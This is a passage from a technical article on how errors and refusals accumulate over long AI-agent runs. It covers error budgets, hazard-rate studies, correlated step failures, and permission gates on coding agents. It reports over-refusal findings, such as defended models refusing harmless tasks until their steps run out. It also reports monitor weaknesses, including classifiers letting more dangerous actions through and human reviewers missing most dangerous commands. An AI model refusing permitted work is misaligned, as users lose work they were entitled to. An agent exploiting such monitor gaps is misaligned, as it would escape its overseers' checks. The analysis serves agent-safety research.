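The union bound depends only on the total error budget, so the developer can give some steps more of it than others. Li shows that an equal split gives a better guarantee under the chain rule, but the difference is tiny at these levels. With two steps and a 5% budget, putting the whole budget on one step guarantees 95% success, while splitting it equally guarantees 95.06%.

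The easiest way to reduce the calibration data needed is to assign no error budget to steps that can't cause the declared harm. If the harm is an unauthorised payment and an agent can make payments at only ten of its 50 steps, the whole budget can go to those ten. Each then gets 0.5% instead of 0.1%, and the minimum calibration set falls from 999 cases to 199. This only works when the harm is narrowly defined. For leaks of private data, even a web search can be harmful, because the agent may put the data into the search terms.

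Robotics has an established method for dividing the remaining risk among steps. A vehicle whose position is uncertain must follow a route that keeps its probability of hitting anything along the whole way below, say, 1%. Engineers call this a joint chance constraint and commonly use the union bound to split it into a separate limit for each moment. An equal split makes the vehicle keep a wide margin everywhere, even in a narrow gap. In 2008 Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams proposed iterative risk allocation, which starts with an equal split and plans a route. It then moves spare risk from moments when the vehicle is far from any obstacle to moments when the limit restricts the route, and plans again. The total risk limit stays the same, but the vehicle can take a better route.

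An agent's developer can do the equivalent by taking risk budget from steps that the gate would accept even under a very strict limit, and giving it to steps where a strict limit causes many refusals and so reduces coverage. A motion planner can compute the risk at each moment from a model of its sensor and steering errors, but the agent's developer has only labelled examples. The developer should therefore choose the split on separate data, because adjusting it to the calibration set can invalidate the guarantee. Shrinking a step's budget also increases the calibration data it needs. A step with a budget of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 calibration cases of its own.

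### Runs of unknown length

An equal split requires the developer to know the number of steps in advance, which is rarely possible with an agent that chooses its own actions. The developer can instead shrink the budget at each step, fast enough that the sum never exceeds the total α however long the run lasts. For example, step t can get α/(t(t + 1)), because the fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1.

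With α = 5%, the first step gets 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the fiftieth 0.002%. Calibrating step 50 separately would take at least 50,999 cases, and step 200 would take at least 803,999. Some series shrink more slowly, but any series with a finite sum eventually gives very little to late steps, which is awkward for agents that read first and act at the end. Setting a maximum length is often more practical. An agent that must hand over after 50 steps can have 0.1% for each step, and runs that end earlier leave part of the budget unused.

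The developer can also budget for the average length. Suppose that, at every position, the failure rate among runs that reach it is at most a. The probability that a run reaches step t and fails there is then at most a × Pr(T ≥ t). Adding these up over all t gives

run risk ≤ a × E[T],

where E[T] is the expected number of steps. At a = 0.1% and an average of 20 steps, run risk is at most 2%, even if a few runs go on for 200 steps. The 2% is an average over all tasks, so someone who regularly delegates the longest ones could face a much higher risk. The average length can also change when the developer updates the agent or its users bring different work.

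### Does the hazard stay constant?

Extrapolating to longer runs assumes that all steps are equally risky, which neither rule does. A developer who finds that 9.6% of ten-step runs fail might infer a hazard of 1% per step and predict that 39.5% of 50-step runs will fail. Researchers have tested this kind of inference on tasks with countable steps and on realistic software work.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the constant-hazard formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, the longest task it completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At s = 50%, raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases that length from 69 steps to 693.

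They then tested language models on a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In each turn, it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would produce that result, but the model's accuracy on the first turn was well above that.

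To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history was entirely correct, and it fell further as they added errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Only the decline with a correct history raises the hazard, because the hazard covers only runs with no earlier failure. Self-conditioning adds failures to runs that have already failed, which increases the sum in the union bound but not run risk.

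When the history was correct, larger models mostly avoided the decline in accuracy over 100 turns, but they still showed self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering showed none, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test with all the additions in a single turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, or about one error in 10,000 steps if the error rate per step is constant. A 0.1% failure rate is therefore achievable when each step is a lookup and a sum. Real tool calls are more varied, and Sinha and colleagues note that their task doesn't reproduce the sources of error in those calls.

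For realistic work, most of the evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR gives agents software tasks and records how long human experts take to do them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that agents have a constant hazard, meaning that an agent still on track has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, because a longer task has more steps that could each end the attempt. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, and the 80% horizon would be about a third as long.

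The measured gap was larger. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Agents failed more often on short tasks than a constant hazard predicts. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord withdrew the half-life hypothesis after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to METR's data:

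success at length t = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the scale and k the shape. At k = 1 the hazard is constant, below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were clustered around 0.6, and for humans the figure was about 0.37.

The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, the two shapes give the following predictions.

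| Prediction | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on an eight-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 104 seconds | 6 seconds |

METR uses a logistic curve. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) gives this curve's horizon at success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. Ord reports that the logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them. A developer with a run budget of 1% therefore can't get a usable figure from these curves.

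### Why falling curves don't prove a falling hazard

Differences in task difficulty can make the hazard seem to fall over a run, even when it is constant for each task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 1% per step and the other half 10%. The average hazard is 5.5% at the first step. By step 21, most of the hard runs have failed, so the remaining runs are mainly easy ones and their average hazard is 2.2%. Extrapolating from the first step would predict that 94% of 50-step runs fail, but the true figure is 69%.

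METR's results show such differences between tasks. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any of METR's logistic curves with β of 1 or less. In these curves, the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the ratios that Kwa and colleagues measured are in this range. A hazard that rises within every task can also produce these curves.

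Zhao's alternative is to compare repeated runs of the same task. Two attempts at a one-hour task involve two hours of exposure to failure. If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the agent should succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks more often than it succeeds once on two-hour tasks.

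They were more frequent for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data release, even when Zhao paired only runs from different batches to reduce the effect of shared technical faults, and each result was statistically significant on its own. In the newer release, Zhao could run the same test on five leading models and got this result for three. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that humans had completed while being timed, the result was significant for none of ten models. Zhao found no statistically significant evidence of a falling hazard in the main analyses. Zhao also cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which a single attempt succeeds half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times the length at which four attempts all succeed half the time, whereas a constant hazard predicts a factor of four.

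This is moderate evidence against a falling hazard in the strongest models, and weaker evidence for a rising one. The inference assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task is equivalent to the first hour of a longer one. METR's data can't confirm either assumption, because no task appears at more than one length. Task difficulty may also grow faster than the time a human needs, which would give the same result even if the hazard stayed constant during a run.

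Human time is an imperfect measure of exposure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between two and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily with the logarithm of time. A constant hazard per minute would make a 30-minute task much harder than a two-minute one. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

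Data are scarcest for long runs. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 release (2026) has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has warned since May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. None of these studies counts tool calls, so their results can't be used to estimate a particular agent's hazard per step. Extrapolating from short runs could overstate the risk of long ones if tasks vary in difficulty, as in the 94% prediction above, or understate it if accuracy declines during a run, as it did for Qwen3-32B. A developer who plans to let an agent take 200 steps needs calibration runs of that length.

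## When errors in different steps are correlated

Run risk depends on how failures at different steps are correlated, which can't be determined from per-step failure rates. Researchers have begun to measure this correlation in agents built on language models.

Lin and colleagues give a minimal example. An agent takes two steps, and a single toss of a fair coin decides both. In the first version, both steps succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated at each step, meaning its stated confidence matches its success rate. The whole run also succeeds half the time. In the second version, step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails. Each step still succeeds half the time, so the agent is still calibrated at each step, but the run never succeeds. Multiplying the two confidences gives an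 estimated chance of success of 1/4 for the run in both versions, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

The second version relies on local labels, which record only whether a step met its own goal. If the labels recorded whether the whole task could still succeed, step 1 would count as a failure every time, and 50% confidence in it would no longer be calibrated.

For two steps, one correlation is enough to correct the product. Let u₁ and u₂ be the success rates of the steps over all runs, and let ρ be the correlation between their outcomes, which is 0 if they are independent. Then

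Pr(both succeed) = u₁u₂ + ρ × √(u₁(1 − u₁)) × √(u₂(1 − u₂)).

In the coin example this is 1/4 + ρ/4, which gives 1/2 at ρ = 1 and 0 at ρ = −1.

When failures are rare, correlation between steps can lower the run risk much more than it can raise it. If two steps each succeed 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the run risk is 1.99%. The strongest possible positive correlation lowers it to 1%, while the strongest possible negative correlation raises it only to 2%.

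### The general identity

For longer runs, Lin and colleagues compare each step's success rate over all runs with its success rate over clean runs, meaning those with no earlier failure. Let uₜ be the first rate and vₜ the second, so that vₜ is one minus the hazard. Let Rₖ be the probability that the first k steps all succeed. For a run of T steps,

R_T − u₁u₂…u_T = Σ Rₖ₋₁ × (vₖ − uₖ) × (uₖ₊₁…u_T),

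where the sum goes from k = 2 to T. The left side is the error from multiplying the step success rates.

The right side comes from taking the product of the u's and replacing each u with the matching v, one at a time from left to right. Once every factor is a v, the product equals R_T by the chain rule. Each term in the sum is the change caused by one replacement. Its first factor is the probability of reaching step k without a failure. The second is the success rate of step k in runs with no earlier failure minus its success rate in all runs. The third is the product of the u's that have not yet been replaced.

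The middle factor depends on a correlation:

vₖ − uₖ = ρₖ × √(uₖ(1 − uₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁).

The prefix coupling, ρₖ, is the correlation between success at step k and having no earlier failures. Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the correct probability that every step succeeds if ρₖ is zero at every step, but underestimates it if ρₖ is positive at every step.

The first and third factors in each term are at most 1, so the error is at most the sum of the gaps |vₖ − uₖ|. This bound weakens as runs get longer because fewer of them are still clean, which increases the last square root in the formula for the gap. That square root is 1/3 when 90% of runs are still clean, 1 when half are, and 3 when 10% are. For a 20-step run with a 10% failure rate at each step, a constant coupling of about 0.13 is enough to push the bound above 1, which makes it uninformative because two probabilities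 can't differ by more than 1.

The identity is exact at any length. It multiplies the growing square root by Rₖ₋₁, and the product, √(Rₖ₋₁(1 − Rₖ₋₁)), is never more than 1/2. The simple bound is loose because it omits the factor Rₖ₋₁.

### Coupling in a simulated household

Lin and colleagues measured the coupling in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does chores. They used two small open-weight models and allowed up to 50 steps per run. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 runs of 134 different games and completed the chore in 51.4% of them. Llama-3.1-8B completed it in 31.7% of 416 runs, also over 134 games. (They discarded another 96 Llama runs because the benchmark's planner took too long.)

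Each game came up three or four times on average, so repeated attempts at the same game could be compared. Without that comparison, hard games would make it look as if early errors caused later ones, even if they didn't.

The planner can compute how many steps remain to the goal from any state. Under the main label, a step succeeds if it doesn't increase this number. One alternative label requires only that the action be admissible in the current state, and another requires that the step lower the number. The table shows the coupling within games, with 95% intervals in brackets.

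| A step succeeds if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| it doesn't move away from the goal | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| its action is admissible | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| it moves closer to the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

The measured coupling varies by a factor of ten or more depending on the label. The main label is lenient because a step that achieves nothing still passes. Lin and colleagues consider it too weak to measure coupling reliably. The other two labels give clearly positive coupling for both models.

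Even the weak coupling under the main label has a large effect over many steps. For Qwen, the figures were:

| Steps | Product of step success rates | Realised rate of no failed step | Difference | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.132 | 0.233 |
| 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 | 0.135 | 0.757 |

At 50 steps, the realised rate is about twice the product. Part of the difference probably comes from some games being harder than others, since the coupling was 0.079 when all games were pooled, more than double the value within games. The bound holds at both lengths, but at 50 steps it is too loose to be useful.

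The realised rate differs from the rate of completed chores, because an agent can avoid every backward step and still wander until its steps run out, or make a mistake and repair it. In Qwen's runs with an error, the first error came about a third of the way through on average, at a step where the model stated 86% confidence in its action. In 60% of these runs, the agent later returned to where it had been before the error, as measured by the steps still needed to finish the chore. Only 10% went on to complete the chore, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps used in undoing the error.

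This is direct evidence of positive coupling in a setting where later steps use the results of earlier ones. The evidence comes from one simulated benchmark and two small models, so the coupling could be quite different in leading agents working on real software.

### Overconfident steps

The true success rates aren't available to a monitor during a live run. It can multiply the agent's stated confidences instead, but if these are too high at every step, the overestimates compound. Lin and colleagues separated this effect from dependence between steps by giving Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chains of four unrelated questions. The questions were either school mathematics problems or trivia, and the model answered them either in one conversation or in separate ones. Each of the four conditions had 150 chains, and a chain succeeded if all four answers were right.

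Only the mathematics questions in a shared conversation showed a measurable correlation between errors, averaging 0.089 for each pair of steps (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). In that condition, the results were:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Average product of stated confidences | 84.0% |
| Product of actual step accuracies | 37.2% |
| Chains that succeeded | 42.0% |

Overconfidence raised the product of the step confidences by 46.8 percentage points, while ignoring dependence between steps lowered it by 4.8. A logistic regression trained on five summaries of the confidence scores, with no model of dependence, cut the calibration error for whole chains from 0.420 to 0.145. A developer who finds that multiplied confidences are far too optimistic should therefore check the step scores before looking at correlation, since positive correlation would make the product too pessimistic.

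The ten-to-one ratio won't carry over to every agent. No question in a chain used the answer to an earlier one, so the design removed most of the ways one error can cause another. Even the correlation of 0.089 is uncertain, because it was the only positive result in four tests and Lin and colleagues didn't correct for testing several conditions. In ALFWorld, dependence alone accounted for 13 points by step 20. The agents' step confidence there was also too low on average at all 50 steps, so dependence and low confidence would both tend to make the product too pessimistic.

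Stated confidences have one advantage over average success rates, because they can vary with the task. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with two steps that always succeed, and half are hard, with two independent steps that each succeed half the time. Each step succeeds in 75% of all runs, and multiplying these averages gives 56%, but the true success rate is 62.5%. An agent that recognises the hard tasks would state 100% or 50% at each step, and the products, 100% and 25%, would match the true success rates for the two kinds of task. Good confidence scores can therefore capture correlation that comes from difficulty, but not the effect of an earlier mistake that the agent hasn't noticed.

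### Fewer failed runs, with more failures in each

If each step's failure rate stays the same, positive correlation makes failures more likely to occur in the same runs, so fewer runs contain any failure. Li works through an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time and whose failures have a correlation of 0.298.

| | Independent steps | Correlation of 0.298 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one step fails | 9.75% | 8.33% |
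| Both steps fail | 0.25% | 1.67% |
| Expected failures per 100 runs | 10 | 10 |

Whether the correlation helps depends on what counts as harm. If one failure is enough to spoil a run, the correlation makes harm less likely. If the second step is a backup that checks the first, and harm occurs only when both fail, it makes harm almost seven times as likely. If each failure does separate damage, such as a wrong payment, the expected damage stays the same but falls on fewer users.

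Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), by contrast, take it as a sign of positively correlated errors when a model's success rate falls faster on longer tasks than a constant failure rate per step would predict. They reason that an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. In *Beyond pass@1*, they ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks of four lengths and found this faster fall in some of them. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. Treating long tasks as about four times as long gives a predicted success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%.

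If each step's success rate were fixed, positive correlation would have made the decline smaller than predicted. A faster decline suggests that the steps of longer tasks are harder, or that the hazard rises during a run. One of the paper's findings fits the first explanation: GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing even the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. The faster decline isn't general, since eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same fourth-power calculation predicts, though some only narrowly.

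The disagreement partly comes from comparing different things. Suppose each of two steps fails independently in 10% of runs, so run risk is 19%. Now suppose a failure at step 1 raises the chance of failure at step 2 to 60%, while runs without a step 1 failure are unaffected. The agent now fails at step 2 in 15% of all runs, but run risk is still 19% because every additional failure occurs in a run that had already failed. Multiplying the steps' overall success rates, 90% and 85%, would give a run risk of 23.5%, which is too high.

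There is good evidence that language models are more likely to make errors when earlier errors are in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed failed attempts at a problem to 11 models before asking them to try again. Performance on eight reasoning tasks dropped by 10–20%, and the new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Neither outside feedback nor a successful self-check eliminated the effect. Sinha and colleagues found that models also err more often after seeing their own mistakes, including on ALFWorld and two other agent benchmarks. In their number-adding task, removing the earlier turns from the model's history reduced this effect.

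Contagion doesn't raise run risk. It still matters a great deal if a run can survive one error but not three, or if a person has to clean up after each error.

### Li's two-stage pipeline

A developer who can show that errors in different steps are positively correlated can justify a tighter limit on run risk than the union bound gives. Li tried this with the security agent that classifies network traffic and then identifies the attack variant. Each stage of that agent fails if its set of candidate labels does not include the true label.

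In an earlier version of the study, the correlation between the two stages averaged 0.78, but most of it was an artefact. The second stage had to name an attack technique, and the labels assigned exactly one technique to each traffic category. In all 20,958 samples that Li checked, the second label added no information to the first, so the stages tended to fail together regardless of what the models had learned.

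Partial overlap between labels has a similar effect. Suppose that missing the broad category always means missing the specific variant too. If the broad stage fails at rate p and the specific one at a higher rate q, Li shows that their correlation must be

√(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))).

If every failure at one step also counts as a failure at the next, the correlation between the two steps' errors depends only on their failure rates. At rates of 4% and 5%, it is 0.89 for any model. Agent logs contain this artefact if each step is labelled by whether the task can still succeed, because every "no" carries over to all later steps. The run's success rate then equals the last step's success rate.

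Li then replaced the second stage with the separate task of distinguishing four attack variants within one category. The correlations for the six language models now ranged from −0.042 to 0.049 on a dataset of denial-of-service attacks, and from 0.145 to 0.780 on a dataset of probing attacks.

To find out where the remaining correlation came from, Li paired the first stage of one model with the second stage of another. On the probing data, the correlation averaged 0.509 when the two stages came from different models and 0.513 when they came from the same one. The correlation disappeared when Li shuffled the samples. So some samples are hard for every model at both stages, and using a different model for the second stage wouldn't make the failures independent. The experiment can't detect contagion, because Li scored the second stage on the same samples whether or not the first stage got them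 right.

### When an audit beats the equal split

The alternative to splitting the pipeline's 10% limit equally between the two stages is to audit the finished pipeline by running it on fresh labelled samples and counting the runs in which either stage failed. Li used this count to compute an upper bound on run risk that holds with 95% confidence.

| Samples in each audit (denial-of-service / probing) | Average upper bound on run risk |
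|---|---|
| 397 / 109 | 12.4% |
| 3,500 / 1,376 | 8.6% |

The small audit gave a looser limit than the 10% that the equal split provides without an audit, and the large audit's limit was 13.7% tighter. The equal split's limit holds on average over calibration sets, while the audit's applies to the pipelines actually tested. The large audit's limit was below 10% in only seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. These were all six on the probing data, where the stages often failed together, and one on the denial-of-service data.

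The number of samples an audit needs grows with the inverse square of the margin between the true run risk and the limit, so halving the margin requires about four times as many.

Li also tested a modular method, which puts an upper bound on each stage's failure rate, adds the two bounds, and subtracts a lower bound on how often both stages fail together. With the large audit, its average limit was only 0.6% tighter than the equal split's, because each of the three bounds needs its own safety margin. The method subtracts nothing until the audit has found at least one joint failure.

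Putting the measured correlation directly into the two-step formula also gave an average of 8.6%, but these estimates carry no guarantee. In two of the 12 combinations, the estimates were below the observed run risk.

### Three or more stages

With two stages, run risk is the sum of their failure rates minus the rate at which both fail. With three, the failure rates of single stages and pairs are not enough to determine it. Li proves this with two hypothetical populations of runs that differ in run risk even though these rates are the same. In both populations, each stage fails in half of runs and each pair of stages fails together in 27% of runs, which is a correlation of 0.08.

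| Number of failed stages | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
| One | 0% | 69% |
| Two | 69% | 0% |
| Three | 4% | 27% |
| Run risk | 73% | 96% |

Independent stages would give a run risk of 87.5%, between the two. Population B's run risk is higher than that, even though every pair of its stages is positively correlated. Positive dependence is certain to lower run risk only under a stronger condition called association, which limits how all the stages behave together, not just in pairs.

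Lin and colleagues' prefix coupling does distinguish the two populations, because it compares each step with everything before it. At the third stage, it is 0.61 in population A and −0.43 in population B.

Pairwise data can still give a valid upper bound on run risk, but subtracting the overlap of every pair from the sum of the failure rates is a mistake. If three stages always fail in the same runs, at a rate of 5%, the failure rates add up to 15%, and so do the three overlaps. Subtracting gives a run risk of zero, when the true figure is 5%.

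The valid method, which goes back to a 1976 result by David Hunter, subtracts fewer overlaps. It treats the stages as points joined by a spanning tree, which connects all K stages with K − 1 lines and no loops. Run risk is at most the sum of the failure rates minus the overlaps between stages joined by a line. This holds because, if we start from any stage and add the others outwards along the tree, each new stage can add only runs in which it fails and the neighbour it is attached to does not. In the example with three stages that always fail together, the bound is 15% − 10% = 5%, which is the true run risk. In populations A and B it is 150% − 54% = 96%, which is the true value for B and too high for A.

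Li's experiments cover only two stages, where there is just one possible tree and the formula is exact, so the method remains untested on longer pipelines. For an agent that takes 50 steps, the tree needs 49 overlaps. If each step fails in 0.1% of runs, no overlap can be larger than 0.1%, so a developer would need at least 2,995 labelled runs for a 95% chance of seeing a given overlap. With that many labelled runs, it is simpler to count the runs that failed.

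## How repeated abstention reduces coverage

Refusals build up over a run in the same way as errors. Suppose a gate allows each proposed step with probability c, independently of the other steps, and the first refusal ends the run. The chance that a run of T steps finishes is then

run coverage = c^T.

A gate that allows 99% of steps lets 60.5% of 50-step runs finish, and one that allows 98% lets only 36.4% finish. For 200-step runs, the figures drop to 13.4% and 1.8%. For 95% of 50-step runs to finish, the gate can block only about one step in 1,000, which is also the highest error rate per step that keeps run risk to 5%.

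### Justified stops and false alarms

A refusal is justified if the step would have done harm. Otherwise it is a false alarm. The gate's refusal rate is

(share of harmful steps × share of those it catches) + (share of harmless steps × false-alarm rate).

An agent usually proposes far more harmless steps than harmful ones, so false alarms can make up most refusals even if the gate rarely misjudges a harmless step.

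Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 steps in runs of 50, and 500 of them are harmful. A developer is considering lowering their gate's limit on accepted loss from 0.2% to 0.1% per step.

| | Limit of 0.2% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful steps allowed | 200 | 100 |
| Harmful steps refused | 300 | 400 |
| Harmless steps refused | 700 | 1,600 |
| Step coverage | 99% | 98% |
| Run coverage | 60.5% | 36.4% |
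| Runs with harm before any stop | 7.6% | 3.1% |

The stricter gate catches 100 more harmful steps, but these look much like ordinary work, so it also refuses 900 more harmless ones. If the gate had refused no harmless steps, halving the limit would have lowered run coverage only from 86.1% to 81.8%.

The last row uses a formula from Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, which treats harm and stopping as competing ways for a run to end. If each step has a chance e of doing harm and a chance g of a refusal, the chance that harm comes first within K steps is

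e/(e + g) × [1 − (1 − e − g)^K].

If the runs continued after each refusal, harm would occur in 9.5% and 4.9% of them. The figures in the table are lower partly because the runs are shorter, and a gate that refused steps at random would also shorten them.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how false alarms from guardrails affect agents that control a body in a physical environment. The agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a guardrail, 59.2% with a guardrail that had a 2.7% false-alarm rate, and 45.2% with one that had a 26.8% rate.

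The effect on task success also depends on the kind of work. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo, these checks lowered success on legitimate tasks by up to 76 percentage points where those tasks had the same structure as an attack. The checks raised success on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark with a simulated user, because a policy violation there already makes the task fail.

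### When refusals cluster

The formula c^T assumes that refusals are independent, but a gate is likely to refuse many steps on some tasks and almost none on others. Suppose it refuses 0.1% of steps on 90% of tasks, and 9.1% of steps on the remaining 10%, which involve a production database. The average refusal rate is still 1%, but 85.7% of 50-step runs finish instead of 60.5%. Fewer than 1% of the database runs finish, so a team that works mainly on databases would find the agent almost useless.

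Measuring false alarms per run avoids the independence assumption. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) counts a harmless task as a false alarm if the defence causes any unnecessary refusal during the run. MAGE, an existing defence, raised false alarms on three of ten database tasks, while the paper's own method raised none on 50 tasks across four domains. With only 50 tasks, the method's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

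### What happens after a refusal

The table shows how coverage depends on the response to a refusal, assuming 50-step runs and independent refusals of 1% of steps.

| After a refusal | Resulting coverage |
|---|---|
| The run ends | 60.5% of runs finish |
| A person supplies the step and the agent continues | The agent does 99% of steps, and 39.5% of runs need a person at least once |
| The agent finds a permitted alternative half the time; otherwise the run ends | 77.8% of runs finish |

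Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, tested the second arrangement with a stronger model in place of the person. A small language model proposed each step of 100 short office tasks, and a gate sent a step to a larger model if it rated the step likely to fail. With 30% of steps handed over, the share of runs that succeeded rose from 48% to 69%. Handing over the same share of steps at random gave 60%, which was not significantly different statistically from 69%. In 55% of all runs, the two models shared the steps and succeeded, so at most 14% of runs succeeded with the small model alone, although it did 70% of the steps.

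Retrying after a refusal works only if the next attempt has a real chance of avoiding another one. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Shawn Li and Yue Zhao (2026) tested small models that had been trained to resist planted instructions. Each model got 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, with up to ten steps per task, and the refusals came from the model itself, not a separate gate. A version of Mistral-7B with a defence called SecAlign refused at the first step on 46% of tasks. If it had refused each attempt independently at that rate, about one run in 2,000 would have had ten refusals in a row. Instead, it ran out of steps on 99% of tasks, compared with 50% for the undefended model. With the same defence, Llama-3-8B went from 13% to 36%. Meta's version of SecAlign, on Llama-3.1-8B, reached only 14%, so repeated refusals until the steps run out aren't inevitable.

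Even when a refusal is justified, the agent may give up on the rest of the task. *AgentGuard* (2026), which adds 15 learned rules to a coding agent, prevented abnormal actions in 129 executions and preserved all the harmless work in 100 of them. In total, 55 executions lost harmless work that the agent could have completed. *AgentGuard* identifies continuing safely after a block as the main remaining problem.

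### Permission gates in use

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published how often the gates on their coding agents refuse actions. Anthropic's Claude Code uses rules to allow file reads and edits inside the project, and sends riskier actions, such as shell commands, to a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by employees.

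OpenAI's agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. The reviewer saw 720 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer path after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

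The table converts these rates to whole runs. It assumes that every action has the same refusal rate and that refusals are independent.

| Event | Rate per action | Runs of 50 actions with at least one | Runs of 200 actions with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: false alarm | 0.4% | 18.2% | 55.1% |
| Codex: any denial | 0.07% | 3.4% | 13.1% |
| Codex: denial that ends in a question to the user | 0.03% | 1.5% | 5.8% |

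The two products' figures aren't directly comparable. The Codex rates cover all actions and include justified denials. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its sample includes calls that the rules allow without review. If the sample excludes those calls, the Claude Code figures apply to runs with 50 or 200 classifier checks, which would contain more actions than checks.

The sandbox accounts for much of Codex's low rate. In a sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer accepted 99.1%. If each of the 50 actions in a run needed review and had a 0.9% chance of denial, 36% of runs would include at least one denial. OpenAI's *Auto-review* therefore advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox boundary first.

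The one observed figure for whole runs comes from *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions analysed by a team at the software company Gusto included a denial, justified or not. If each classifier check had an independent 0.4% chance of refusal, that would correspond to about 26 checks per session. Vorwerck doesn't give session lengths, and longer sessions with clustered denials would fit equally well.

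After a first denial, Claude Code and Codex both let the run continue and return the reason to the agent, which may look for a safer alternative. Claude Code involves the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. If errors were independent and the false-alarm rate were 0.4%, three particular checks in a row would all be false alarms about once in 16 million times. Three denials in a row therefore almost always occur because the agent keeps trying something harmful or the classifier keeps making the same mistake.

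Anthropic's figures also show that reducing false alarms let more dangerous actions through. The classifier's fast first stage had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, which would cause at least one false alarm in 98.8% of 50-check runs. A slower second stage reviews whatever the first one flags and lowers the rate to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases.

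Asking a person more often may not make up for those misses. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that frequent false alarms can make people less reliable as a fallback. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

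### Runs still going at a late step

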